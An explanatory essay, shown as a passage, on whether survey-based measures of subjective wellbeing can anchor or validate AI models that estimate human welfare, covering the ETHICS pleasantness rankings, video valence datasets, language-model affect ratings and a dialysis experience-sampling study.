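# Can the science of subjective wellbeing ground machine estimates of human welfare?

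## What a welfare estimator needs, and what wellbeing surveys offer

A welfare estimator is a computer model that takes a description of a situation, a person or an action and outputs a number for how good it is for the people affected. Any machine that weighs outcomes for people needs such numbers, whether it advises on medical treatments or recommends videos. Psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring subjective wellbeing, which is how people report judging their lives and feeling from moment to moment. The best-known welfare estimators were instead trained on crowd workers' opinions of short hypothetical scenarios. It's an open question whether survey data would work better, either for training such models or for checking them.

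### Typed-in values and learned ones

In early programs a person supplied the numbers. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe JEREMY, a program that implements the utilitarianism of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham: the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. The user names each person whom an action affects, picks one of five levels from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and enters how likely that is: very (0.8), somewhat (0.5) or not very (0.2). The program then computes, for each action,

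net pleasure = sum over all affected people of (pleasure × likelihood)

and recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose someone is choosing between a concert that will very likely be somewhat pleasurable and a trip with a slim chance of being very pleasurable. Multiplying pleasure by probability gives the concert 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the trip 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so JEREMY picks the concert. But the 2 is a convention, and if "very pleasurable" counted as 5 instead, the trip would score 1.0 and JEREMY would pick it.

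Anderson and colleagues conclude that a machine can follow Bentham's theory at least as well as a person can, if it has the data that a person would need. The arithmetic is trivial, and nearly all of the difficulty is in getting the data. They moved on from JEREMY, however, because most ethicists think that maximising net pleasure can permit violations of people's rights, such as killing one person to save five. Their next system, MedEthEx, balances several duties, using a principle learned from medical cases on which ethicists agree. It still needs welfare numbers, because one of the duties is beneficence, and someone has to supply a figure, from −2 to 2, for how each action affects the patient's quality of life.

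Later work replaced typed-in values with learned ones. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues trained language models on crowd workers' rankings of scenarios by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. Training on rankings puts the model's scores in order, but their zero point and unit remain arbitrary.

A worker who ranks two scenarios this way is arguably guessing at a fact. *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019), by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares ways of improving lives, gives the analogy of two people who disagree about which of two oddly shaped jars holds more water. Neither is making a moral judgment, and if they can measure the jars, they should stop guessing. The institute thinks the same applies to disagreements about which of two outcomes raises wellbeing more, once people agree on what wellbeing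 is.

### Three things to measure

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), part of its guidelines for national statistical offices, divides subjective wellbeing into three components. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgment of their life. Affect is a person's feelings and mood at a given time. Eudaimonia is a person's sense that they are living well and that what they do has meaning.

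The standard measure of life evaluation is a single question about life satisfaction. Interviewers ask "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" and people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting life satisfaction data from representative household samples.

Affect has several instruments. In experience sampling, people record how they feel at random moments of the day; in day reconstruction, they divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Large surveys use a cruder format, in which people rate from 0 to 10 how much of yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm or sad. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) rules that format out for samples below 2,000 people, because anyone's yesterday may have been unusual. (So one person's answers are a reasonable label for that day, and a poor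 one for that person's life.)

Surveys measure the sense of meaning by asking people to rate from 0 to 10 how worthwhile they feel the things they do in life are. Longer questionnaires add items on autonomy and accomplishment. This is the least settled of the three components. The Happier Lives Institute leaves it out of its own comparisons because researchers have collected little data on it and it isn't clear what the questions measure. According to the OECD, countries have converged in how they measure life satisfaction but still measure affect and eudaimonia in different ways.

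The choice of wellbeing component affects an estimator's results. In research quoted by the Happier Lives Institute, Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone report that people's feelings vary by day of the week and show no correlation with education, whereas life evaluations correlate strongly with education and don't vary by day of the week. A model trained on life satisfaction would therefore tend to give higher scores to people with more schooling, while a model trained on daily mood mostly wouldn't. The institute would rather use data on feelings, but it uses life satisfaction as a proxy because most of the existing data is on life satisfaction. That question takes about 30 seconds to answer, while a day reconstruction takes about 40 minutes.

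### Experienced and decision utility

Economists long had a reason to ignore all of these instruments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, they came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which people reveal when they choose, because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) argues that this confuses decision utility with experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, while experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels as the person lives through it.

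Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility.

People with working memories make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter gradually raised the temperature to 15°C. Asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the short trial and more. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, under which the remembered unpleasantness of an episode is close to the average of its worst moment and its end, and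 duration hardly counts. Among patients undergoing a colonoscopy, that average correlated at 0.67 with their later overall rating of the procedure. The procedure's length correlated with the rating at 0.03, even though some procedures were much longer than others.

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. When people compare descriptions of a short and a long painful episode side by side, they almost always avoid the extra pain, but when they judge such descriptions one at a time, most of them use the peak-end rule. Scenario ratings collected as training data may therefore depend on whether raters see the scenarios together or separately.

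The remedy that Kahneman and colleagues propose is to record feelings as they happen and add them up over time. Write u(t) for how someone feels at time t, with 0 for neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and T for the length of the episode. Its total utility is then

U = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

where v is a function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0. They derive this from three conditions: adding a stretch of neutral feeling changes nothing, raising the feeling at any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one stretch with a better one makes the whole better. If equal steps on the rating scale also stand for equal differences in feeling, v drops out and the total is just the area under the curve.

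The formula depends on that neutral zero. A pleasantness ranking doesn't have one, and neither does the life satisfaction scale, where 0 means "not at all satisfied". The time-use diaries that the OECD recommends have one, since people rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant).

Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where someone has already judged experienced utility to be a relevant standard, and they don't think it covers everything that matters. Philosophers disagree about how much else there is. For hedonists, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so reports of momentary feeling come close to measuring it directly. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, and a person may never notice that they haven't. On objective list theories, goods such as knowledge or friendship count in their own right,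 whatever their effect on pleasure or desire. The usual test case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give someone the perfect illusion of, say, writing a great novel. A person on the machine might rate their life 10 out of 10, yet many people would refuse to plug in (though the entry warns against dismissing hedonism on that basis alone). Among works on AI, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls wellbeing "notoriously difficult to formalise", and *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that the rival goods support one another, with virtues helping people reach meaningful goals, and those goals bringing satisfaction and happiness. If that's right, self-reports would pick up some of the other goods indirectly, but a model could still predict people's reports perfectly and get their wellbeing wrong.

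### Anchoring and validating

One way a developer could use wellbeing data is to anchor an estimator on it, which means training or calibrating the estimator on the data so that the data determine what its numbers mean. For example, a developer might train a model on 50,000 descriptions of people's circumstances, each paired with that person's own life satisfaction. If the model then scores one option 0.5 above another, the 0.5 means half a point on the life satisfaction question. If the difference lasts a year for one person, it comes to half a WELLBY, a unit equal to one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

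Validating an estimator means testing its output against a measurement that was not used to train it. Suppose a developer has a model trained on pleasantness rankings, and 200 volunteers keep a diary for a day and rate each episode from −3 to +3. The developer gives the model the descriptions of the episodes and checks whether it ranks each volunteer's episodes in the same order as the volunteer did. Because the check only compares episodes within one person's day, it doesn't matter if one volunteer's 2 means the same as another's 3.

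An instrument can be good for one of these jobs and poor for the other. Anchoring takes a lot of data, covering all the situations the estimator will be used in, in a unit that means the same thing throughout. Validation can work with a few hundred reports if they are close to what the estimator is supposed to predict. The diaries would make a decent test, but 200 ordinary days are far too few to train on and probably leave out rare events such as funerals. Life satisfaction data is plentiful and comes on a standard scale, which suits anchoring, but it's much too coarse to show whether a model was right about a single experience, such as a bad lunch.

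*Position* (2026) calls for language models optimised for their users' wellbeing. Users who opt in would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only where the measure had proved valid. One drawback of training a model on a measure is that the measure is then no longer an independent check on that model.

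### Five questions for any measurement

Whether a particular measurement suits either job depends on the answers to these questions:

1. Is the report about something lived or something imagined?
2. Is it repeatable?
3. Do the numbers mean the same across people?
4. Does it isolate the effect of one event or action?
5. Does it cover situations that nobody has yet lived through?

Reports about imagined situations are forecasts, and people are bad at forecasting even their own feelings. Kahneman and colleagues cite two experiments in which people had the same ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music repeatedly for a week and couldn't predict how their liking for it would change. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that many such errors arise because people judge a lasting state by what it is like to enter it. A crowd worker who ranks scenarios is making this kind of forecast for a stranger.

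A measurement must be repeatable to be useful, but repeatability isn't enough. As the Happier Lives Institute points out, bathroom scales may show the same figure every morning, and they still don't measure height. When people answer a life evaluation question twice, between a day and two weeks apart, their answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.7. This limits what validation against survey answers can show. If the correlation is 0.6 and nothing real has changed in between, even a perfect estimate of people's underlying satisfaction would correlate with their answers at only about √0.6, or 0.77. This kind of noise affects averages over many people much less.

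A program like JEREMY adds up numbers from different people, so differences in scale use (how a person maps feelings onto numbers) affect the total. In the colonoscopy research, an observer estimated some patients' discomfort every minute, and the peak-end average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. Kahneman and colleagues take this as evidence that people share a common scale. It's less clear how far this extends from pain in one hospital to life satisfaction in different countries. The OECD accepts that scale use differs but holds that researchers can deal with this without dismissing the data. One partial fix for affect is to subtract a person's average negative rating from their average positive one, so that a habit of giving high numbers to everything roughly cancels out.

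Life satisfaction scores make it especially hard to isolate the effect of one event. The OECD recommends measures of subjective wellbeing because they register the combined impact of events across many parts of life. This is useful for monitoring a country, but it makes the effect of a single action harder to estimate. Someone who reports a 7 after changing jobs may have been a 7 before, or may just have recovered from the flu. To isolate the effect of the job change, researchers need reports from before it, a comparison group, or ideally a randomised experiment. Episode ratings get closer because they record the activity and the feeling together, but people choose their activities, and someone who is already cheerful may be more likely to call a friend.

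Finally, surveys cover only lives that people have led, while an adviser has to compare options that mostly won't happen. Scenario judgments have an advantage here, since a crowd worker can rank anything that somebody can describe, including life on Mars or the effects of a drug that no one has taken. But any report about a situation nobody has lived through is imagined. An estimator anchored on lived experience would have to extrapolate to such situations, and nobody could check the extrapolation until someone had lived through them.

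## Models trained on how pleasant scenarios sound

The rankings that Hendrycks and colleagues collected belong to ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing language models on morality. Four of its parts cover justice, duties, virtues and everyday moral intuitions, and the fifth, the utilitarianism task, covers wellbeing. A model trained on this task takes a sentence or two about someone's situation and outputs a number for how pleasant it is.

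### Writing and ranking the pairs

In spring 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues recruited English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers who passed a qualification test wrote pairs of similar first-person scenarios and marked which was more pleasant for the person in it. In one pair, the narrator is on a first date, and their mother insists on getting text messages during it in one scenario and on coming along in the other. In another pair, the narrator bites into an apple or a Tide pod (a capsule of laundry detergent) that looks sweet but turns out to be sour.

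The workers had to rank scenarios from the perspective of "a typical person from the US", not by their personal opinions. They also had to make the difference subtle and avoid giveaways, such as $10 in one scenario and $100 in the other. Pleasantness included things like finishing a novel or helping a friend. The labels also mix how a moment feels with its consequences. In a practice example about playing a computer game, the worst version is the one where the cat spills coffee on the computer, because that can cost a lot of money.

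Seven other workers then ranked each pair, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it if a majority, meaning at least four, agreed on the ranking. About 23,000 pairs remained. This filter was looser than the one used for three of the other parts of ETHICS, where at least four workers out of five had to agree.

### From rankings to scores

The model reads one scenario s at a time and outputs a score U(s). Nobody gives it a correct score to aim for. Instead, the training rule turns the scores of two scenarios into a probability that people prefer the first:

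P(s₁ preferred to s₂) = σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the workers preferred s₁, the penalty for that pair is −log P, and training adjusts the model to make the average penalty small.

Suppose the model gives 2.0 to playing a game with a cat asleep on one's lap, and 0.5 to playing the game and getting scratched. The difference is 1.5, so P is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. If the model reversed the scores, P would be 0.18 and the penalty 1.70. Training would also adjust the scores about four and a half times as strongly, so the model learns more from a pair it orders wrongly than from one it orders correctly.

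Adding 100 to every score would change the cat scenarios' scores to 102.0 and 100.5, but the difference would still be 1.5 and every prediction would stay the same. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a negative score doesn't mean that a situation is bad for the person in it. This causes trouble when a program adds up scores across people. An action that gives one person a 3 has a higher total than an action that gives two people 1.4 each (3 versus 2.8). If the developer adds 1 to every score, the second action has the higher total (4.8 versus 4).

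Doubling all the scores does change the predictions, and in the cat example the difference becomes 3 and P rises to 0.95. But the training rule only uses which scenario won, so stretching the scores reduces the penalty on every pair the model already orders correctly. How far the scores spread depends on details such as how long training ran, so the unit has no fixed meaning. A developer could fix this by training on vote shares, so that a pair that split four to three would have a target gap of ln(4/3), or 0.29. The unit would then measure how strongly raters agree. The gap between dry and wet socks would be about as large as the gap between a healthy leg and a broken one, because nearly everyone prefers the first in each pair.

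The accuracy test doesn't need a zero or a unit, because it only checks whether the preferred scenario in each pair gets the higher score.

Hendrycks and colleagues published some of the scores that one model, RoBERTa-large, had learned. It gave 0.2 to a cup being half full and −1.7 to its being half empty. Winning $100,000 got 15.2, but winning $101,000 got 14.9. The workers had avoided comparing amounts of money, so the model had probably seen few such pairs. Saving 1,000 lives got 8.8, and saving a million got 9.3.

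The workers ranked how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it, and someone who has saved a million people probably doesn't feel a thousand times better than someone who has saved a thousand. So the last result, 9.3, may be a fair score for the rescuer, even though it looks like indifference to numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues do find that bias elsewhere, since the model scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. The rescuer's score also leaves out the million people rescued. To count them, a program would have to score their situations too and add everything up, which would require the missing zero and unit.

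### Accuracy then and now

In 2020 the best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 82% of the ordinary test pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. It got 67% on a harder set, which Hendrycks and colleagues assembled from pairs that two small models tended to get wrong. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples and rated each scenario from 1 to 10, got 74% on the ordinary pairs and 65% on the harder set.

In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 of the hard pairs. It got 88% right, with a margin of error of about six points either way because the sample was small. They showed it both situations and asked which one a normal American would prefer. This method doesn't produce a score for either situation, whereas the 2020 models had to score each one without seeing the other.

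Smaller open models do less well. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had models label the pairs themselves by searching for labels that don't contradict one another and that help predict one another. This raised Llama 3.1-70B's score from 76% to 82%. The wellbeing pairs were the hardest of the four parts of ETHICS they tested, which they attributed to the difficulty of weighing consequences across several people. That explanation seems doubtful, because each pair is about how pleasant things are for one person. A likelier cause is that the two scenarios in some pairs are about equally pleasant. In one pair, the narrator plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles every time he gets caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining, and many older siblings would prefer the nap.

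The available results for stronger models cover other parts of the dataset. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored between 92% and 96% on everyday moral judgments with their best prompts. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so current ones would probably score above GPT-4's 88% on the wellbeing pairs.

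### Agreement with whom?

Thomas and colleagues point out that such tests measure agreement with the dataset's labels. In the wellbeing pairs, the labels are guesses about how a typical American would feel in a made-up situation. No one involved needed to have experienced the situation, and workers who had were still supposed to ignore their own tastes. A model could therefore match every label even if no one had compared its scores with feelings people reported.

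The filtering makes high accuracy easier to reach. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025), in *JETHICS*, built a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS in which three or four raters checked each label against their own idea of wellbeing. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. For the wellbeing pairs it was 0.18, compared with 0.59 to 0.78 for the other categories. (Kappa can look too low when nearly all the answers are the same, but that could affect the other categories too.)

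Takeshita and Rzepka don't find the low figure surprising, since wellbeing is subjective. They dropped the examples on which raters split, so they think the dataset's quality didn't suffer. On 1,000 of the remaining pairs, GPT-4o's answers matched 93.4% of the labels. This is a good result on questions that people mostly agree about, but someone who asks an AI adviser whether to spend the evening at a party or at home needs an answer that fits them, and the filter removes the kind of pair on which tastes differ.

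Filtering also can't remove mistakes that raters share. If healthy people generally overestimate how miserable a chronic illness is, most raters will agree on the wrong ranking, the pair will stay in the dataset, and a model will gain accuracy by learning the mistake.

There is also some doubt about what models need to know to do well. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used an off-the-shelf OpenAI model to turn the scenarios into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts. They found the single direction along which the embeddings varied most and ranked the pairs by their position along it. They used the workers' labels only to determine which end was pleasant and where to draw the line between the two answers. This method got 73.9% of the pairs right, nearly matching the 74.6% that the language model BERT-large achieved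 after training on the full training set. With 300 directions, the best result was about 82%.

Freire and colleagues conclude that models pick up some understanding of human wellbeing from ordinary text. Word choice can explain much of the models' success on ordinary pairs, because pleasant scenarios contain pleasant words. In 2020, a simple model that averaged the meanings of the words and ignored their order got 68% of the ordinary pairs right, but only 43% of the hard ones. The better scores therefore probably do reflect some knowledge of what people like, though that knowledge still comes from how people write about situations. Freire and colleagues also warn that a single number per scenario may miss long-term effects, and that the raters were mostly American.

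### Raters who had just watched something

One way to get closer to experience is to have raters watch videos. For *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) collected short clips from Instagram and Reddit, removed the sound, and built two datasets. In Video Cognitive Empathy, which has 61,046 clips, about 13 workers watched each clip and chose which of 27 emotions it made them feel. In Video to Valence, which has 26,670 of the same clips, workers watched two clips and judged which was more pleasant. The researchers kept a pair only if at least eight of nine workers agreed.

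The emotion labels are reports of feelings that people had just had. The pleasantness labels in Video to Valence are forecasts about other viewers, made by workers who had just watched both clips themselves. The instructions asked which clip *other* workers would find more pleasant, with the worker's own view as a fallback in uncertain cases. The instructions also suggested that workers might imagine being in the scene.

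Because the datasets share clips, Mazeika and colleagues could compare the two kinds of label. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict the pleasantness rankings from the reported emotions, and it was right on 89.6% of the test pairs. Predictions from reported joy alone were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. So what people expect others to find pleasant fits what viewers say they felt, which is modest validation of a kind the text scenarios lack. The 89.6% figure somewhat overstates the agreement, though, because the researchers chose many pairs because their emotion labels differed a lot, and then discarded pairs the workers disagreed on.

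Video models can also learn the rankings, using the same sigmoid rule as for text. The best one, which was first trained to recognise human actions, ranked 86.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 63.4% for a version without that training.

The main weakness of these labels is that they cover such short experiences, with clips averaging 14.3 seconds. A rating of one clip can't show whether an hour of such clips leaves someone cheerful or drained, or how the hundredth cat video compares with the first. Mazeika and colleagues hope that such models could help recommender systems move beyond maximising watch time, but for that purpose the effect of an hour's viewing matters more than the effect of a single clip.

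The labels describe viewers' feelings, which can differ from those of the people in the clips. Some of the clips came from hashtags and forums about accidents and failed stunts, where a viewer may be amused because someone else got hurt. A high score for such a clip applies only to the viewer, and the injured person needs a separate estimate. Mazeika and colleagues discourage using their annotations in deployed systems, mainly because emotional responses vary with culture and personality.

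### Asking the model directly

A developer can also ask a language model, instead of raters, how something would feel. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chat models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Each model rated each outcome in a separate prompt. Two of them, kimi-k2.5 and gpt-5-nano, also rated the outcomes with their earlier ratings in view, and with all the outcomes listed in a single prompt.

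To describe the results for gains, Marks and Vollberg fitted the curve

rating = β × (amount in pounds)^ρ

where β is the rating of a £1 gain and ρ gives the shape. If ρ is 1, ten times the money gets ten times the rating, and if ρ is near 0, all amounts get nearly the same rating. They fitted losses in the same way, with separate values. When the nine models rated each outcome alone, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, so the ratings shot up for tiny amounts and then almost levelled off. When the two models rated all the outcomes together, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.98, which is close to a straight line. The fitted curves imply these ratings:

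| Model and condition | £1 gain | £10 gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| kimi-k2.5, each outcome alone | 18 | 29 |
| kimi-k2.5, earlier ratings in view | 11 | 40 |
| kimi-k2.5, all outcomes together | 5 | 42 |
| gpt-5-nano, each outcome alone | 27 | 39 |
| gpt-5-nano, earlier ratings in view | 21 | 46 |
| gpt-5-nano, all outcomes together | 2 | 15 |

A test like the one in ETHICS would not detect this, because every row puts £10 above £1 and would get full marks for order. But suppose a program used kimi-k2.5's ratings as welfare scores to choose between giving £1 to each of ten people and giving £10 to one person. With the separate ratings, the ten small gifts would score 184 in total and the single large gift 29. With the joint ratings, the gap would be much smaller, at 46 to 42.

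Eight of the nine chat models also tended to rate gains more intensely than equal losses when they saw each outcome alone, and the ninth gave mixed results. The gap was largest for gemini-3-flash, which rated gains of £6 to £12 at almost the full +50 and losses of the same size at about −25. A program that added up those ratings would count taking £10 from one person and giving it to another as an improvement. People in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally, and people usually weigh losses more heavily when they make choices. When the outcomes appeared together, the asymmetry disappeared for gpt-5-nano and reversed for kimi-k2.5.

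Marks and Vollberg aren't sure where the asymmetry comes from. Training chatbots to be agreeable might have caused it, but it also appeared in a base model, which had not yet had that training. They suggest that the models may have learned it from human language, which uses positive emotion words more often than negative ones. If that's right, any estimator that learns about feelings from text could have the same problem, including the ones trained on ETHICS.

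Marks and Vollberg told each model that it was a participant in a study and asked for its own rating, in the first person. They didn't test whether models can predict how a particular user would feel about losing £10. A model might answer that question quite differently, which would affect how much the finding matters for welfare estimates. The comparison between separate and joint ratings also covers only two models, and the joint version changed the format of the answers as well as the context. Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ratings also became straighter when the models gave them one at a time with earlier ratings in view. Both models' ratings straightened in the same way in a second study about stock prices.

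### What scenario judgments are good for

Scenario judgments still have advantages over surveys, most obviously cost. Mazeika and colleagues paid 35 cents for each Video to Valence task of 15 pairs, so nine opinions on a pair cost about 21 cents. A day reconstruction takes each participant far longer and covers only what happened to that person on that day.

Researchers can also change one detail of a scenario and keep everything else fixed. The two dates with the interfering mother differ only in whether the narrator has to text her or she comes along, so ranking them isolates the effect of that detail. No life satisfaction survey could pick up something so small. According to Mazeika and colleagues, rankings are also more repeatable than ratings and more consistent from one rater to the next. Raters who only have to say which of two scenarios is better don't need to map feelings onto numbers,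 so differences in how raters use a scale don't arise.

Comparing descriptions of experiences side by side can correct a mistake that people make when they choose from memory. Most participants in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the trial with more total pain, whereas people who compare descriptions of such episodes almost always avoid the extra pain. If the aim is to estimate the total of what someone feels, the comparison gives the right answer in this case.

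The biggest advantage of these models is that they can cover situations that surveys and experiments can't. No survey will ever include enough people who have eaten a Tide pod to measure the effect on their wellbeing, and no ethics board would approve an experiment. An adviser still has to steer people away from eating one, and a crowd worker's guess is adequate for that. When a new product or medical procedure appears, a developer can also have scenarios about it written and ranked within days, long before anyone could measure its effect on people's lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that earlier work, by several of the same researchers, used wellbeing scores to steer AI agents, which constantly encounter situations that no survey covers.

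Imagination is probably most reliable when the difference between two scenarios is large, immediate and familiar, and least reliable for lasting conditions that the raters have never experienced. A developer could use scenario judgments to cover a wide range of situations, but set the zero point and the unit using another source, such as people's ratings of their own experiences. Suppose a scenario-trained model scores diary episodes that volunteers have lived through and rated from −3 to +3. If episodes that the model scores at 1.2 have an average rating of 0, and those it scores at 3.4 have an average rating of +1, then 1.2 is the neutral point, and 2.2 points on the model's scale correspond to one point on the diary scale. A few hundred episodes might be enough to estimate this conversion for ordinary days, but not for unusual events such as a funeral or eating a detergent pod.

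## Mood on dialysis: experience sampling against imagination

When people rate moments as they live through them, the scale can have a neutral zero, which scenario rankings lack. Experience sampling is the most direct way to collect such ratings. Researchers used it to compare the moods dialysis patients reported with healthy people's guesses about life on dialysis, and the guesses were off by about a quarter of the scale.

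### Beeps and buttons

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave each participant a Palm Pilot, a handheld computer, to carry for seven days. For most participants, it beeped once at a random moment in each 90-minute period of the day. They then rated their mood just before the beep by tapping one of five buttons: very pleasant (2), slightly pleasant (1), neutral (0), slightly unpleasant (−1) or very unpleasant (−2). They also rated pain, tiredness and nine specific emotions from 0 to 6.

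The researchers averaged each person's answers, then averaged those results across the group. Someone who taps 1, 1, 0, 2 and −1 has an average of 0.6. The beeps come at random, so a person who spends a quarter of the day in a bad mood should get about a quarter of the beeps during it. The average of the answers therefore estimates the person's average mood over time. The estimate for one person is still rough. If someone's answers have a standard deviation of 1, 40 of them estimate the week's average to within about 0.3, or somewhat less precisely if moods carry over from one beep to the next.

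People miss some of the beeps. The average response rate is around 79%, according to m-Path's *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, but it varies a lot between studies and between participants. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2022), a review of 488 studies, found lower rates in studies with more prompts or more days. In the largest sample in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025), participants gave an average of 66 usable answers to about 112 prompts, sent four times a day for four weeks. Missed beeps do little harm if they are unrelated to mood, but if people ignore them when they feel terrible, the estimate of average mood will be too high.

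### Errors of memory

Asking people at the end of the week how they had felt would be much cheaper, but their answers would depend on memory, which tends to follow the peak-end rule and neglect duration. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable and so added to the total discomfort, yet these patients rated the whole procedure as less bad. In another experiment, people watched film clips lasting about 45 seconds or two minutes. Once the researchers controlled for the peak and the end, a clip's length barely correlated with how people later rated it (0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones).

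Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues combined 174 results of this kind in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022). The peak and end correlated with later evaluations at 0.58, while duration had essentially no effect. But the average of people's feelings during an experience predicted their evaluations about as well. So a remembered rating can be a fairly good guide to how good an experience was on average, but it is a very bad guide to how long the experience lasted.

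The results for everyday life are less consistent than those for colonoscopies. Several earlier studies were small, and some found no effect of peaks or ends once they controlled for average mood. Scharbert and colleagues used four samples, with 1,889 people and 131,575 momentary answers, and found that peaks and ends disproportionately influenced how happy people later said they had been. The size of the effect depended on the wording of the question, and the best or worst weeks mattered more than single moments. In earlier research, momentary and retrospective reports typically correlated between 0.4 and 0.8, so a developer who replaces one with the other will often get different labels for the same person.

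### Adding up moments

Kahneman and colleagues propose adding up momentary feelings. Random sampling can estimate the total without a continuous record, which nobody could keep for a week, because the total is the average multiplied by the length of time. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, defines a person's happiness over a period as that average. If someone's mood averages 0.70 over 112 waking hours, the total is about 78 point-hours, the same as 39 hours of "very pleasant" and 73 hours of "neutral".

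That comparison treats the steps between buttons as equal, so that an hour at −2 cancels an hour at +2, but the steps may not be equal.

The sum also ignores order. A week that starts badly and ends well has the same total as that week in reverse, although many people would prefer the first. Kahneman and colleagues defend this by arguing that the total isn't an evaluation from any particular point in time, so no moment should count for more because it is recent or near.

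A third assumption is that each rating reflects whatever happened before it. In their example, how much someone enjoys a strenuous afternoon walk depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. A researcher who adds up the person's ratings captures this effect, because the person rates the walk as they actually felt it, but a welfare estimator that adds one fixed score for tennis and another for a walk would miss it. Kahneman and colleagues also include later effects, treating a Kenyan safari and the slide shows afterwards as parts of a single outcome. An estimator that scored only the trip would miss the pleasure of talking about it.

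Finally, the same number has to stand for the same feeling throughout. Kahneman and colleagues accept that this probably fails across radically different situations, such as infancy and adulthood. It may also fail when someone becomes seriously ill, and this possibility is one of the main objections to the dialysis study.

### The patients and their matches

People with end-stage kidney disease need a machine to filter their blood, usually three times a week for about three hours each time. They also have to follow a strict diet and drink very little. Riis and colleagues wanted to know why these patients rate their lives much higher than healthy people expect. Healthy people might underestimate how well patients adapt, or patients might exaggerate how well they feel, perhaps to avoid seeming like complainers. Momentary reports can help separate these explanations, because if the patients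 were exaggerating in their summaries, their moods during the week should have been worse than the summaries suggested.

The researchers recruited patients at nine dialysis centres around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and healthy controls through newspaper advertisements. The final sample had 49 of each, matched on age, sex, race and education. The patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, and for 3.3 years on average.

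After the week of beeps, everyone estimated what percentage of the time they had spent at each of the five mood levels. The researchers converted these estimates into an average on the same −2 to +2 scale. Everyone also read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated their own moods in that situation the same way. The patients also estimated what their moods would be if they had never had kidney trouble.

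| | Patients | Healthy controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| The same week, from memory | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A typical week, estimated at the end | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Life in the dialysis scenario | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Life without any kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The difference in measured mood, 0.13, was not statistically significant. The groups also didn't differ significantly in any of the nine emotions, in pain or tiredness, or in life satisfaction, measured by an extra question on a tenth of the prompts. The patients remembered their week accurately, so there was little sign that they exaggerated. The controls remembered theirs as worse than it had been.

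The controls expected their mood to be unpleasant on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients' mood was pleasant on average. The description doesn't seem to have been too bleak, because patients who read it gave almost the same estimate as for their own typical week.

### The error in the labels

If a developer used the controls' answers to label the dialysis scenario, the label would be −0.38, while the patients' reports average 0.70. That is an error of 1.08 points on a scale that spans four points. Using a hundred times as many raters would shrink the label's random error from 0.11 to about 0.01, but the label would presumably stay near −0.38.

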